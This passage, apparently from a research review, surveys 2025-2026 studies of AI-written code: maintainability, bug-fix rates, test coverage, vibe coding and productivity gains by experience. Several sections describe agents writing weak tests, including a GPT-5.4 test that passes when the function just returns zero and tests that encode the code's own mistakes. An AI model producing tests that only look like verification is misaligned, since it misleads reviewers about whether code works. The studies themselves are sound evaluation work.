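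How often code is rewritten is an imperfect measure of its quality, because people also rewrite good code to add features, and they leave bad code alone when nobody uses it or they are afraid to touch it. So Rahman and colleagues also looked at why people changed the lines. After correcting for classification mistakes, they estimated that about 24% of later changes were bug fixes, for both agent and human code. The margins of error were around four percentage points for supervised agents and five for Devin, so there could still be a modest difference.

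Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found such a difference in 182 projects, where they followed lines of code from May 2025 to May 2026, the most recent data of any of these comparisons. People changed agents' code about as often as human code, but fixed defects in it at a 49% higher rate. When Rahman and colleagues ran this design on their own data, the result depended on which software they used to identify the bug fixes. Xia and Miller had checked their classification against 100 commits and found very good agreement, so we can't dismiss their result. It is the best evidence that agents' code contained more defects, but it isn't conclusive.

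These studies agree more about who does the repairs. In 2025 it was mostly people, who made 87.7% of the commits that later modified agents' code in Rahman and colleagues' data. That share has probably fallen since, as agents have taken on more work of every kind.

### Whether another developer can extend it

The most direct test of whether code is maintainable is to have somebody else change it. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) did this in *Echoes of AI* with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, volunteers added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, about half of them with AI help. In the second, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

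Developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for those who inherited code written without AI, but the difference could easily be chance. Their finished code scored 8.49 and 8.44, respectively, on a 10-point maintainability scale, which was not a significant difference either. So the experiment found no penalty for AI-assisted code.

It could have missed one. The data are compatible with AI-assisted code taking 90 minutes less to extend or 38 minutes more, and 38 minutes is over a fifth of the typical time for the comparison group. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was too small to detect small effects reliably. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase finished, and if really bad code made some of them give up, their experience isn't in the results. The second phase was randomised but the first wasn't. People who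 liked AI used it, so the experiment compares code by AI enthusiasts with code by everyone else. (The lead researcher also works for CodeScene, the company that makes the maintainability score, though it isn't obvious which result would suit it.)

The one warning sign was that developers who extended AI-assisted code made an already complicated method worse in 55% of cases, against 31% for the other group. They also removed complicated methods more often (20% against 9%), so the evidence is mixed, but the worsening resembles the extra complexity in Cursor projects.

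### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears when we look at what each group of researchers measured, and for how long.

| Study | When the code was written | Software | How long followed | AI code compared with human code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borg and colleagues | Late 2024 | One small application | One later change | No detectable difference |
| He, Miller and colleagues | 2024 to August 2025 | Projects with 10 or more stars | At least five months after adoption | Similar warnings for its size, 9% more complex |
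| Popescu and colleagues | June to August 2025 | All kinds of public projects | Three weeks | Changed slightly sooner |
| Rahman and colleagues | Up to August 2025 | 215 established projects | At least five months | Changed no sooner |
| Xia and Miller | May 2025 to May 2026 | 182 projects | Up to a year | Changed about as often, with more bug fixes |

The recipe application had about 2,500 lines before anyone changed it. A developer can read all of that in an afternoon, so a clumsy method does little harm. In a system of a million lines, nobody knows all the code, and developers have to trust that each part follows the same conventions. If AI code tends to work but ignore those conventions, we'd least expect to see the harm in a small application.

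The length of a study matters for a similar reason. One slightly awkward feature is easy to extend, but fifty of them, each written to fit around the last, may not be. Borg and colleagues isolated AI code, but their experiment covered only one handover, so it couldn't show this effect. He, Miller and colleagues watched projects for long enough to see complexity accumulate, but they couldn't separate AI code from the rest of the project.

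AI coding tools have also changed since the recipe experiment. In late 2024, most of its AI users worked with GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, and none handed the whole task to an agent, so they could read each suggestion as it arrived. An autonomous agent may produce several hundred lines before a reviewer sees any of them. The experiment's good result for AI-assisted code might therefore not carry over to code that no one read as it was written.

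However, today's models are much better than any that these researchers studied. None of the comparisons with human code includes changes made after May 2026, and most stop in 2025. The rate of simple mistakes has probably fallen, since a model that runs the program and reads the error messages will catch an undefined variable. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues found some sign of improvement even within their data. Devin's code lasted about as long as human code over the whole period, but longer among pull requests merged after mid-May 2025. Maintainability is harder to predict, because a model can get much better at making code work without getting better at keeping it simple.

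### What is known about the poor share

The evidence on *q* differs for each kind of poor code. Estimates of AI code's maintainability range from about the same as human code to slightly worse. Estimates of its defects range from no difference to about 1.5 times as many bug fixes, or 1.7 times as many issues per pull request in the vendor's count. For security, there is no good 2026 comparison with human code.

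These differences are small next to the growth in volume. GitHub's commits grew about 2.7 times in a year. For simplicity, suppose that AI wrote none of the code at the start of that year and 40% at the end, and that the quality of human code didn't change. The number of poor commits would then grow 2.7 times if AI code is as good as human code, about 3.5 times if it's poor 1.7 times as often, and about 2.5 times if it's poor a fifth less often. To keep the number of poor commits level, the overall *q* would have to fall by more than 60%, and none of the studies found an improvement close to that.

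Most of these studies measure *q* after review, since they follow code that projects had already accepted. If reviewers were rejecting more bad AI code than bad human code, the merged code could look equally good while the reviewers' work grew. Merge rates are weak evidence on whether this happens. In the most popular third of Popescu and colleagues' projects, people merged Copilot's pull requests about 27 percentage points less often than human ones, though merging took about as long. Across all projects, they merged Codex's and Claude Code's pull requests more often than human ones.

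Merge rates are a poor measure of code quality because some tools' code is screened before it reaches reviewers and other tools' code may not be. Copilot can open a draft pull request before anyone has looked at the code, while Codex opens one only after a person approves it, so Codex's worst attempts may never become pull requests. A low merge rate for Copilot could mean that its code was worse or that nobody had screened it first. Either way, reviewers had to sort the good code from the bad, and studies of merged code don't count that work.

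## How much of the new code is tested?

Tests are one of the easiest ways to catch defects before they reach users. If a pull request has neither tests nor a careful reader, users will be the first to find its defects. According to Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), which tracks agents' public activity on GitHub, projects merged 44.3% of 230 sampled agent pull requests with no human reviewer other than the author.

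### How often agents change tests

Amplifying also counted how many merged agent pull requests touched tests in May and June 2026. The share ranged from 17.5% for Jules, Google's agent, to 42.5% for Claude Code. The sample is small, and there is no figure for human pull requests.

Two studies with larger samples found higher rates. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, examined about 33,500 agent pull requests to projects with more than 100 stars. The share that touched a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. The share also varied widely by task. Codex touched tests in 55% of the pull requests that added a feature, but in 8% of those that changed documentation, which rarely needs a test. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, left out changes to comments and found test changes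 in 49.6% of 4,387 agent pull requests that changed working code.

We can judge whether half is a lot by comparing agents with people. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) covers 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026, including 18,375 that agents helped with. Overall, 60.1% of the agent-assisted pull requests and 59.4% of the human ones changed tests. But when the researchers compared pull requests of the same size within the same project, the rates were 55.0% for agents and 45.8% for people.

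Both results are correct, because agents do a larger share of their work in projects that test less. Suppose people include tests in 80% of their pull requests to project A and 30% of those to project B, while agents include them in 85% and 40%. People open 80 pull requests in A and 20 in B, and 70 of the 100 have tests. Agents open 80 in A and 40 in B, and 84 of the 120 have tests. Both groups include tests in 70% of their pull requests overall, although agents include them more often in each project.

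Most of the Java projects were small, with a median of three stars, and the data include only merged pull requests. Some of the "human" pull requests probably contained undetected AI code. Still, this is good evidence that agents include tests at least as often as people do.

Untested code still accumulates. If volume rose to 2.7 times its original level and agents' share went from zero to 40%, as in the earlier calculation of poor commits, the Java rates would mean about 2.5 times as many pull requests without test changes.

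Agents also added new tests more often than people in the same project, in about 7 to 10 more of every 100 pull requests. They modified existing tests in 5 to 8 fewer and deleted them in 1 to 4 fewer. Adding a test is fairly self-contained, but changing an old one requires understanding what it was for. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that no longer checked the right behaviour yet still passed, and so gave no error message. If agents mostly add tests and seldom remove them, developers may inherit large test suites that partly check outdated behaviour.

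### Whether the tests run the new code

A pull request can change a test file without testing its own changes. To check, programmers measure coverage, the share of lines that run at least once during the tests. Dipongkor and colleagues ran projects' tests with and without the agent-written tests for 213 merged pull requests in Java and 1,664 in Python.

The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents had changed in Java, but only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the tests ran none of the changed lines, so a passing result was very little evidence that the new code worked.

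When agents' pull requests included test changes, those changes raised coverage in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. About three quarters of the Python pull requests with no improvement contained new tests, but those tests ran other code.

Error-handling code was the least tested. Tests missed 81% of the new Python lines in error-handling blocks, such as those that decide what the shop's checkout should do when the payment service doesn't respond. The Java figure was 86%, but it is based on only 43 lines.

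People's test coverage is not obviously better than agents'. Milanese and colleagues managed to build and run 95 of their Java projects. When a pull request changed both tests and working code, tests ran 51.3% of the new lines in agents' pull requests and 48.1% in people's, a difference that could be due to chance. When a pull request changed only tests, agents' tests covered 44.5% of the code they touched and people's covered 55.6%, but only 11 projects had such pull requests from both groups.

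### Whether the tests would notice a mistake

A test can run a line of code without checking its result. To check it, the test needs an assertion, a statement that compares the result with the right answer. Without one, the test fails only if the program crashes.

The studies disagree about whether agents or people write better assertions. Milanese and colleagues found that 6.4% of the tests agents added had no assertion or other explicit check, compared with 10.6% of those people added. Part of the gap may be because people more often put their checks in shared helper functions, which the researchers didn't count. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared about 180,000 AI-written test files with 25,000 human ones and found ambiguous or unclassified assertions in 11.58% of the AI tests and 1.46% of the human ones. Agents' tests covered a wider variety of unusual inputs but were flakier, meaning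 they more often passed on one run and failed on the next with no change to the code.

A better method, called mutation testing, is to break the code on purpose and see whether the tests fail. For example, software might change the postcode check to reject every postcode, and a good test should then fail. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports that agents' tests caught 68.1% of 1,962 faults that researchers planted in code agents had just edited, which means many of these tests do check what the code does.

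*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compared three agents with human developers. The table gives averages across projects that varied widely, so its columns can't be multiplied together.

| Author of the tests | Tests written | Lines run by the tests | Planted faults caught | Faults caught per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 503 | 91% | 75% | 0.24 |
| Cursor | 210 | 88% | 65% | 0.44 |
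| Codex | 58 | 76% | 55% | 1.29 |
| People | 752 | 73% | 57% | 3.43 |

Claude wrote nearly nine times as many tests as Codex but caught only about 1.4 times as many faults. Two of the three agents caught a larger share of the faults than people did, but people caught more faults per test. The number of tests is therefore a poor measure of how well the code is protected.

The weak tests tend to check only the case where everything goes well. One task in *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, involved a function that processes incoming email for a document-management program. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tested the function only on messages that the program had already seen, for which the correct result was zero. The test still passed when the researchers replaced the whole function with a single instruction to return zero.

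### Tests that repeat the code's own mistake

An agent that misunderstands a task may write the same misunderstanding into the tests. Suppose its postcode fix also accepts empty postcodes. If it takes the expected results from its own code, it may add a test confirming that an empty postcode is valid. The extra passing test then gives a reviewer more reason to trust the pull request.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) examined whether five language models write worse tests after seeing faulty code. The researchers kept the models' wrong solutions to short programming tasks and then had the models write tests. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. The experiment used small models such as GPT-5-mini and left out the most obvious faults, so today's best models may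 well catch more. The difference between the two rates matters more than their level, because it shows that seeing the wrong code makes the tests worse.

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied what happens to such tests later. They planted faults in 145 past pull requests to the widely used Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept only the faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model then wrote tests for each faulty change without seeing the correct version.

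Between 8% and 17% of the tests, depending on the project, passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse and exposed the fault. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions. After several later commits, 83% to 91% of the tests that had passed only on the faulty code still did so. Anyone who repaired one of these faults would see a test fail and have to work out whether the repair or the test was wrong.

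The design makes this outcome more likely because the model had up to six attempts to revise each test until it passed on the faulty code. Existing test-writing tools work in much the same way, but an agent with a bug report has another source for the right answer. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), AI-written tests caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs when the model could read the bug's context, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught 17.2%. The comparison was uneven because the model had information about the bugs, but the result suggests that the main problem is where the expected answers come from.

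Test counts can make code look worse than it is. If somebody writes a script to rename 200 photos, runs it once and looks at the folder, a test would add almost nothing. A change without new tests may also be safe because older tests cover it. In Dipongkor and colleagues' data, existing tests ran every changed line in 34.3% of the Java pull requests. People also often skipped tests long before they used coding agents. Milanese and colleagues cite a 2017 study of 61 Java projects. In half of those projects, fewer than a quarter of the commits that fixed bugs included changes to tests.

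### Building software without reading the code

Vibe coding means building software by telling an AI what you want, with little or no reading of the code it writes. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025) found 132 accounts of how people checked the results in 101 blog posts, articles and forum threads. In 36% of these accounts, people did no checking beyond seeing whether the program ran. In another 18% they simply trusted the code, and in 10% they asked the AI to check its own work. In 29%, they tested or edited the code by hand. Even some experienced developers pasted error messages back into the AI and accepted whatever fix it wrote.

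Like the posts about "AI slop", these accounts can't show how common each habit is, because the researchers looked for people who accepted AI code with little checking and excluded experienced developers who reviewed it critically.

Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026), in *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, examined 335 GitHub projects whose creators described them as vibe-coded and found test files in 52.8% of them. The rate was about the same (57.0%) in a control group of projects with similar age, language, popularity and activity, but about 90% in popular projects. So the lack of tests may have more to do with projects being small and little used than with vibe coding.

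The share of vibe-coded projects with tests is also rising fast, from 18.2% of those from February and March 2025 to 72.2% of those from October and November 2026. Hora and colleagues suggest that newer agents write tests without being asked, or that vibe coders have become more careful. They didn't assess whether the tests were any good. If nobody reads the code, probably nobody reads the tests either, so a test that repeats the code's mistake could go unnoticed.

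People who vibe code sometimes report enormous output. One of the sources that Fawzy and colleagues cite described producing more than 140,000 lines, including tests and documentation, in just under 15 days. That is over 9,000 lines a day. But the researchers collected what people had written about their work and did not inspect the code, so we don't know whether the program was any good or whether its tests checked anything. Reports like this one are evidence of volume only, until an outsider examines the code. (Rewrites of existing programs are easier to judge, since the old version shows what the new one should do.)

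### How many people check

*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, found that its sources named testing and human review most often as safeguards. It warns that this doesn't show how well they work. The finding also doesn't show how many people use them.

For *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe surveyed 162 people who vibe code: 54 professional developers, 54 novices and 54 people with no programming background. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it. The most common answer among novices was "often", and the only respondents who said they never check were non-developers.

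The survey included only 54 professionals, so the true figure could easily be more than ten percentage points higher or lower. It covered only people who vibe code, so developers in general may check more. But people tend to describe their own habits generously, and the survey didn't measure how thorough the checks were.

All three groups had similar opinions of AI code and agreed that it can look right while hiding deeper problems. But the non-developers were more likely to ask the AI for another attempt instead of debugging, and to give up because they couldn't understand the code. People who spent more hours a week coding without AI checked more often. Once the researchers accounted for habits like this, being a professional no longer predicted how often someone checked.

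Checking the code also takes up much of the time AI saves. In *The Fast and Spurious*, Afroz, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 415 software practitioners. Frequent users of AI reported faster work and more output, but also more code to review and a constant effort to verify what the AI wrote. One respondent estimated that AI gets a task 70% done in a few minutes, but the remaining 30% takes nearly as long as the whole task used to, because the code needs a thorough review. A developer in that position would get most of the speedup only by skipping the review.

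## Do skilled or unskilled programmers gain more?

The share of poor code depends partly on who writes the extra code. If AI mainly raises the output of competent engineers, most of that code comes from people who can judge its quality. Reviewers have to make that judgment if AI mainly raises everyone else's output.

The research seems to conflict. In early trials of autocomplete, less experienced developers gained more. In a large study in the journal *Science*, less experienced developers used AI the most, but only experienced ones produced more with it. In a 2025 trial, AI slowed down very experienced developers. These studies used different tools, classified developers differently and measured gains differently, which explains much of the conflict.

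### The autocomplete trials

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three field experiments with 4,867 developers. *Management Science* published the paper in 2026, but the experiments took place in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot was still an autocomplete tool. Microsoft gave a random half of 1,746 developers access to Copilot in September 2022. The consulting firm Accenture did much the same with 320 developers the next year. A large electronics manufacturer, which the paper doesn't name, gave all its developers access but chose at random which teams got it first.

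Many developers with access to Copilot didn't use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and the share reached 42.5% only after two reminder emails five months later. The researchers therefore scaled up the difference between developers with and without access to estimate Copilot's effect on those who used it. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers with access completed 3.9% more pull requests than those without. On average over those weeks, only about 18% of developers with access had started using Copilot. If the whole difference came from those users, their output rose by 3.9 ÷ 0.18, or about 22%.

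Cui and colleagues' main estimate is a 26% rise in pull requests, with a margin of error from about 6% to 46%. It combines the three companies and gives more weight to weeks when the groups' use of Copilot differed most.

Only Microsoft supplied hire dates and job levels, so the comparison by experience comes from one company. Newer employees completed 39% more pull requests with Copilot, and longer-serving ones 13% more. Junior developers gained 40% and senior ones 7%. Commits and builds showed the same pattern. But even if Copilot helped newer and longer-serving employees equally, a gap this large between them would turn up by chance about one time in five. People often overestimate how strongly the trials show that novices gain more.

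The results are also about newcomers to Microsoft, who aren't necessarily new to programming. Cui and colleagues split developers at the median tenure, which was between two and four years. An engineer who joined in 2021 after a decade elsewhere would probably count as a newer employee.

Newer and longer-serving employees differed most clearly in their use of Copilot. By the end, about 82% of newer employees had tried it, against 72% of the others, and the newer ones were more likely to keep using it. Some longer-serving developers gave up after a short trial, which would lower their group's measured gain even if Copilot helped those who kept using it.

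There is little evidence on whether the extra code was good. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%. At Accenture, the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%. The paper doesn't break approvals down by experience, so we can't tell whether the junior developers' extra pull requests were as good as the senior developers'. It also doesn't count the time reviewers spent on the extra pull requests, and Cui and colleagues note that the reviewer is often a more senior developer.

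### Heavier use by beginners, larger gains for veterans

Daniotti et al. (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, published in *Science*. They trained a classifier to distinguish AI-written from human-written functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) in the programming language Python. Their human examples came mostly from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. To get matching AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. They then ran the classifier on public code that about 160,000 developers wrote from 2019 to 2024.

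By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Developers who had just joined GitHub used it for 37% of their code, while the most experienced used it for 27%.

Daniotti et al. compared each American developer's commits in quarters when they used more AI with quarters when they used less. Going from no AI use to 29% came with 3.6% more commits on average. Senior developers made 6.2% more, while early-career developers had no statistically significant gain. The researchers suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI code and spot its mistakes, but they didn't test this.

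The 6.2% gain isn't directly comparable to Cui and colleagues' 26%, because the 26% is the effect of using Copilot at all and the 6.2% is the effect of a particular amount of AI code. Daniotti et al. calculate that earlier experiments imply a gain of 6.0% to 15.7% for that same amount. The classifier's mistakes also pull the estimates towards zero, so early-career developers may have gained by too little for this method to detect.

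The study also did not assign AI use at random. Developers chose when to use it, and other parts of their work may have changed at the same time. The study covers only public Python code, which excludes whatever the same people wrote for their employers, and its data end before interactive agents spread in 2025. Daniotti et al. left code quality for future research.

### Experts on code they know well

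The best-known result about experienced developers comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to popular open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards.

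The developers each listed real tasks they wanted to do, for a total of 246 tasks averaging two hours. A virtual coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The recorded time included making any changes a reviewer asked for.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%. Before starting, the developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

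In February 2026, METR published results from its larger trial of 57 developers, which began in August 2025 and no longer showed a slowdown. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new recruits. Neither result is statistically significant. The margins of error run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

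The true gains are probably larger. Besides the developers who refused to join and the tasks that participants held back, some participants were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Time was also hard to record because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

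Neither trial included novices, so neither directly tests whether they gain more. The first shows that early-2025 tools didn't help experts on code they knew very well. The second suggests that this changed within about a year.

The developers in the first trial were competent engineers by any reasonable standard, yet they misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. METR later surveyed 349 technical workers, from February to April 2026, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Of the seven people who reported the most extreme gains in the value of their work, two had public output that METR could inspect, and it concluded that both had overstated their gains. So we shouldn't rely on self-reports to settle who gains more.

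### Gains inside Microsoft

Comparing programmers of different skill levels is hard because they also differ in other ways, such as which projects they work on. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing each engineer only with themselves. The study followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks of 2025 and sorted each person's weeks by how much they used Copilot. After adjusting for time spent coding and browsing the web, it found that engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest Copilot use than in weeks without it.

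People may use Copilot more in weeks when everything is going well. To test this, the researchers checked whether engineers also opened more pull requests when they used Microsoft's AI assistant in programs such as Word and Outlook, and found hardly any link. The gain was largest (70%) for pull requests that changed seven or more files, so engineers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pull requests. However, engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' code in heavy Copilot weeks. The researchers take this as a sign that people weren't writing more at the expense of reviewing, but it could equally mean that those were good weeks.

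Heilman and colleagues don't break the gain down by experience, but their subjects were all professional engineers at a large software company. A typical gain near 40% would therefore rule out the idea that AI mainly helps beginners.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) compare programmers with different levels of experience in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*. They studied Microsoft's introduction of two agents, Claude Code and a command-line version of Copilot, from January to April 2026. Early adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than the researchers would have expected without the agents, and the gain didn't fade over the four months.

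At three days of use a week, engineers in the middle of the career ladder gained about 21%. Engineers below them and managers above them gained more. The pattern was the same by years at Microsoft, with the largest gains among the newest and the longest-serving. Murphy-Hill and colleagues excluded anyone with less than six months at the company, but they caution that people in their first year may still have been settling in, in which case the number of pull requests they merged each month would have risen anyway.

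A C-shape would explain why some studies find that juniors gain more and others that seniors do. It also fits what engineers told the researchers. Several seniors said they could give an agent a coding task and do reviews or attend meetings while they waited. One doubted that juniors, who "don't know what they don't know", could use the tools as effectively. Juniors were also slightly less likely to try the command-line Copilot.

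The evidence for the pattern isn't strong. Engineers chose when to use the agents, and the researchers can't tell whether the groups differed because of the tools or because they did different kinds of work. (They are also Microsoft employees, and Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes Copilot.)

### Percentage gains and absolute gains

Nearly all these results are percentages, and a percentage can be large because the starting point was small. Demirer and colleagues divided developers into four groups by how many commits they made before adopting a tool. The table gives the results for interactive agents. The last column is the product of the first two.

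| Commits a week before adoption | Rise with interactive agents | Extra commits a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 217% | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 113% | 1.7 |
| 4.2 | 79% | 3.3 |
| 20.7 | 62% | 12.8 |

The least active developers had by far the largest percentage gain, but it amounts to less than one extra commit a week. The most active group gained about 13 a week and produced nearly 70% of all the extra commits. These numbers are rough because each group's percentage gain is an average of its members' percentage gains. If the busiest people in a group gained proportionally less than the rest, the last column is too high.

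The other two generations of tools show the same pattern. Autocomplete raised commits by 85% in the least active group and 21% in the most active one, while autonomous agents raised them by 105% and 7%. In each case, the most active group still gained the most commits in absolute terms.

The same reasoning applies to Cui and colleagues' trials. Developers who had completed fewer pull requests before the experiment increased their output by 33%, and the others increased theirs by 24%. In absolute terms, the second group would still gain more pull requests if it started with at least 1.4 times as many, which is very likely because the groups were split by earlier output.

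Activity doesn't measure skill, though. A senior engineer might spend the week on design and reviews and commit almost nothing, while a student commits every few minutes. GitHub's public records also miss private work, so someone who makes one public commit a month may be the most senior person on their team at work. The quartiles show that most of the code AI adds doesn't come from people who rarely program, but they don't measure how skilled the people adding it are.

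Suppose activity tracked skill perfectly, and 40% of commits from the least active group were poor, then 30%, 20% and 10% for the more active groups. With these invented shares, 13.1% of all commits would be poor before the tools arrived. After everyone adopted interactive agents, the least skilled would write a larger share of commits, and the poor share would rise to 13.9%. Total commits would grow by about 70% and poor commits by about 80%.

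So even if the least skilled programmers gain three times as much in percentage terms, the change in who writes the code would barely affect the share of code that is poor. Most of the growth in poor code would come from everyone writing more. This assumes that AI doesn't change how often each group writes poor code, which may well be wrong, since groups differ in how carefully they check the code.

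### Writing code and judging it

AI writes much of the code, so programmers who write code slowly have the most time to save. They still need to review the code, and they are often slow at that too, so whether they gain more depends on whether they review it.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers for the hours one task takes, including the time to describe it to the AI.

| | Without AI | With AI, fully checked | With AI, only run once |
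|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Expert, unfamiliar code | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Expert, own project | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

If everyone checks the code fully, the novice saves 40% of the time, while the expert saves 50% on unfamiliar code but takes 20% longer on their own project. If everyone just runs the program to see whether it works, the novice saves 95%, and the expert saves about 88% on unfamiliar code and 50% on their own project. A study that counts commits or pull requests would show the largest gain for the novice who skips the full check.

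This could explain several of the findings. METR's first trial was close to the middle column, because the developers had to get their changes into projects with strict standards, and their measured time included making the changes reviewers wanted. Cui and colleagues counted completed pull requests, so their numbers include the author's gain but not the reviewer's time. If a novice saves 9.5 hours and a senior colleague then spends two hours reading the result, the team still gains overall, but it uses two hours of senior time, which is in shortest supply.

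It also matches Daniotti et al.'s explanation for why senior developers gained more, but their data can't separate that explanation from others, such as seniors choosing better tasks for the AI.

### Familiar and unfamiliar code

Someone who has made 1,500 commits to a project often knows which lines to change before opening the file, so explaining the task to an AI may take as long as doing it. The same person, working in a language they have never used, might have to look up how to write a simple loop, which AI can write immediately. Much of the apparent difference in gains between skilled and unskilled programmers may come from how familiar they are with the code.

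METR's second trial is a weak test of this idea. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer, where less of the code is old and intricate. If AI helped more with new code, they should have gained more than the returning developers. Their estimated gain was smaller (4% versus 18%), but the margins of error overlap so much that this is hardly evidence either way. The groups also differed in other ways, including experience with AI tools.

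Quispe and Xu (2026) found that after developers adopted Claude Code, those who had worked in only a narrow set of languages accounted for more of the first uses of an unfamiliar language than about equally active developers with broader experience. Adoption was voluntary and may have coincided with the start of a new project, so the tool may not have caused the difference.

If AI led skilled programmers to write more code in unfamiliar languages or projects, their competence would depend on which code they were writing. An expert in one language who ships code in another may know how to structure a program and what to test, but miss a mistake that any regular user of the language would catch. For that change, the expert is closer to a novice. So AI could increase the amount of code whose author isn't competent to judge it, even if the number of engineers and their skills stayed the same.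 None of the studies that compare gains by experience record whether the extra code was in a language or project that its author knew.

### Who can check the output

The survey of vibe coders by Fawzy and colleagues is the most direct evidence on how checking varies with experience. People with no programming background were more likely to let the AI write most or all of the code with little intervention. Professionals iterated with it more and gave it more context, such as data and examples.

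Fawzy and colleagues describe a perception-action gap, in which people at every level know that AI code can be wrong, but what they can do about it depends on their experience. All three groups tested manually at about the same rate, so they differ more in what they do when the program fails than in whether they try it out.

The difference seems to come from practice. People who wrote more code without AI checked more often and were less likely to ask the AI for another attempt instead of debugging. People who had been vibe coding for longer were also less likely to ask for another attempt. About half of the professionals spent 11 or more hours a week coding without AI, while 46.3% of those with no programming background never did. But the survey collected self-reports at one point in time, so it can't establish that practice made anyone better at checking, and careful people may just prefer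 to write their own code.

Expertise in another field doesn't seem to be enough to check AI-generated code reliably. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), scientists who program with AI reported checking the code by running it and seeing whether it worked in 52.8% of cases, by reading it in 19.4%, and by using a set of tests in only 2.8%. A scientist may be very good at noticing when a graph looks wrong, but a mistake that shifts every value by 3% still produces a plausible graph.

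Developers also struggle to review agents' code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers who work with agents. Of these, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, 55% had trouble reviewing large changes or changes to many files, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with what agents produce. Only 2% said that reviewing agents' code was generally not a challenge.

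So experience makes someone more likely to check AI code well, but doesn't guarantee it. An expert who gets five times as much code to read can end up checking each change about as well as a novice with plenty of time. Gains in judging code therefore matter most for the claim, and no study here measures them. Heilman and colleagues come closest. They found that engineers gave more reviews in weeks of heavy Copilot use, but they didn't assess the quality of those reviews.

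### People who couldn't program before

All the comparisons of gains leave out people who built their first program with an AI agent, because researchers need some output from before AI to calculate a percentage rise. Demirer and colleagues excluded developers with no earlier commits, and the company studies cover only people already paid to write software.

In one sense, people with no programming background have gained the most. In Fawzy and colleagues' survey, they agreed most strongly that vibe coding lets them build software they couldn't have built otherwise. They are also the least able to judge what they have built.

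How much this matters depends on how the code is used. Of the people with no programming background, 64.8% used vibe coding for hobby or creative projects and 55.6% for personal ones. If a homemade recipe organiser loses a recipe, little harm is done, and nobody else has to review the code. But 27.8% used vibe coding for a job or freelance work, and 16.7% said they had used it for work-related production tasks. That 16.7% is only nine people in a survey of volunteers, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is. For those nine, the important question is whether someone at work who can read code checked it before other people started relying on it.

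## Is the number of competent engineers growing?

There is no direct count of competent engineers, so the evidence comes from the numbers of coding platform accounts, jobs, and students, and from experiments on what people learn when they program with AI.

Counting platform accounts gives the largest estimate, but GitHub's 180 million developers include students who signed up for one course. Since AI makes it easier to start programming, the number of accounts can rise sharply without any increase in people who can review code. Payroll and official employment figures leave out hobbyists, but they also miss people who write and judge code under another job title, such as scientists.

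### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The best employment data come from ADP, a payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used ADP's records on millions of US workers. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and compared workers of the same age in more and less exposed occupations.

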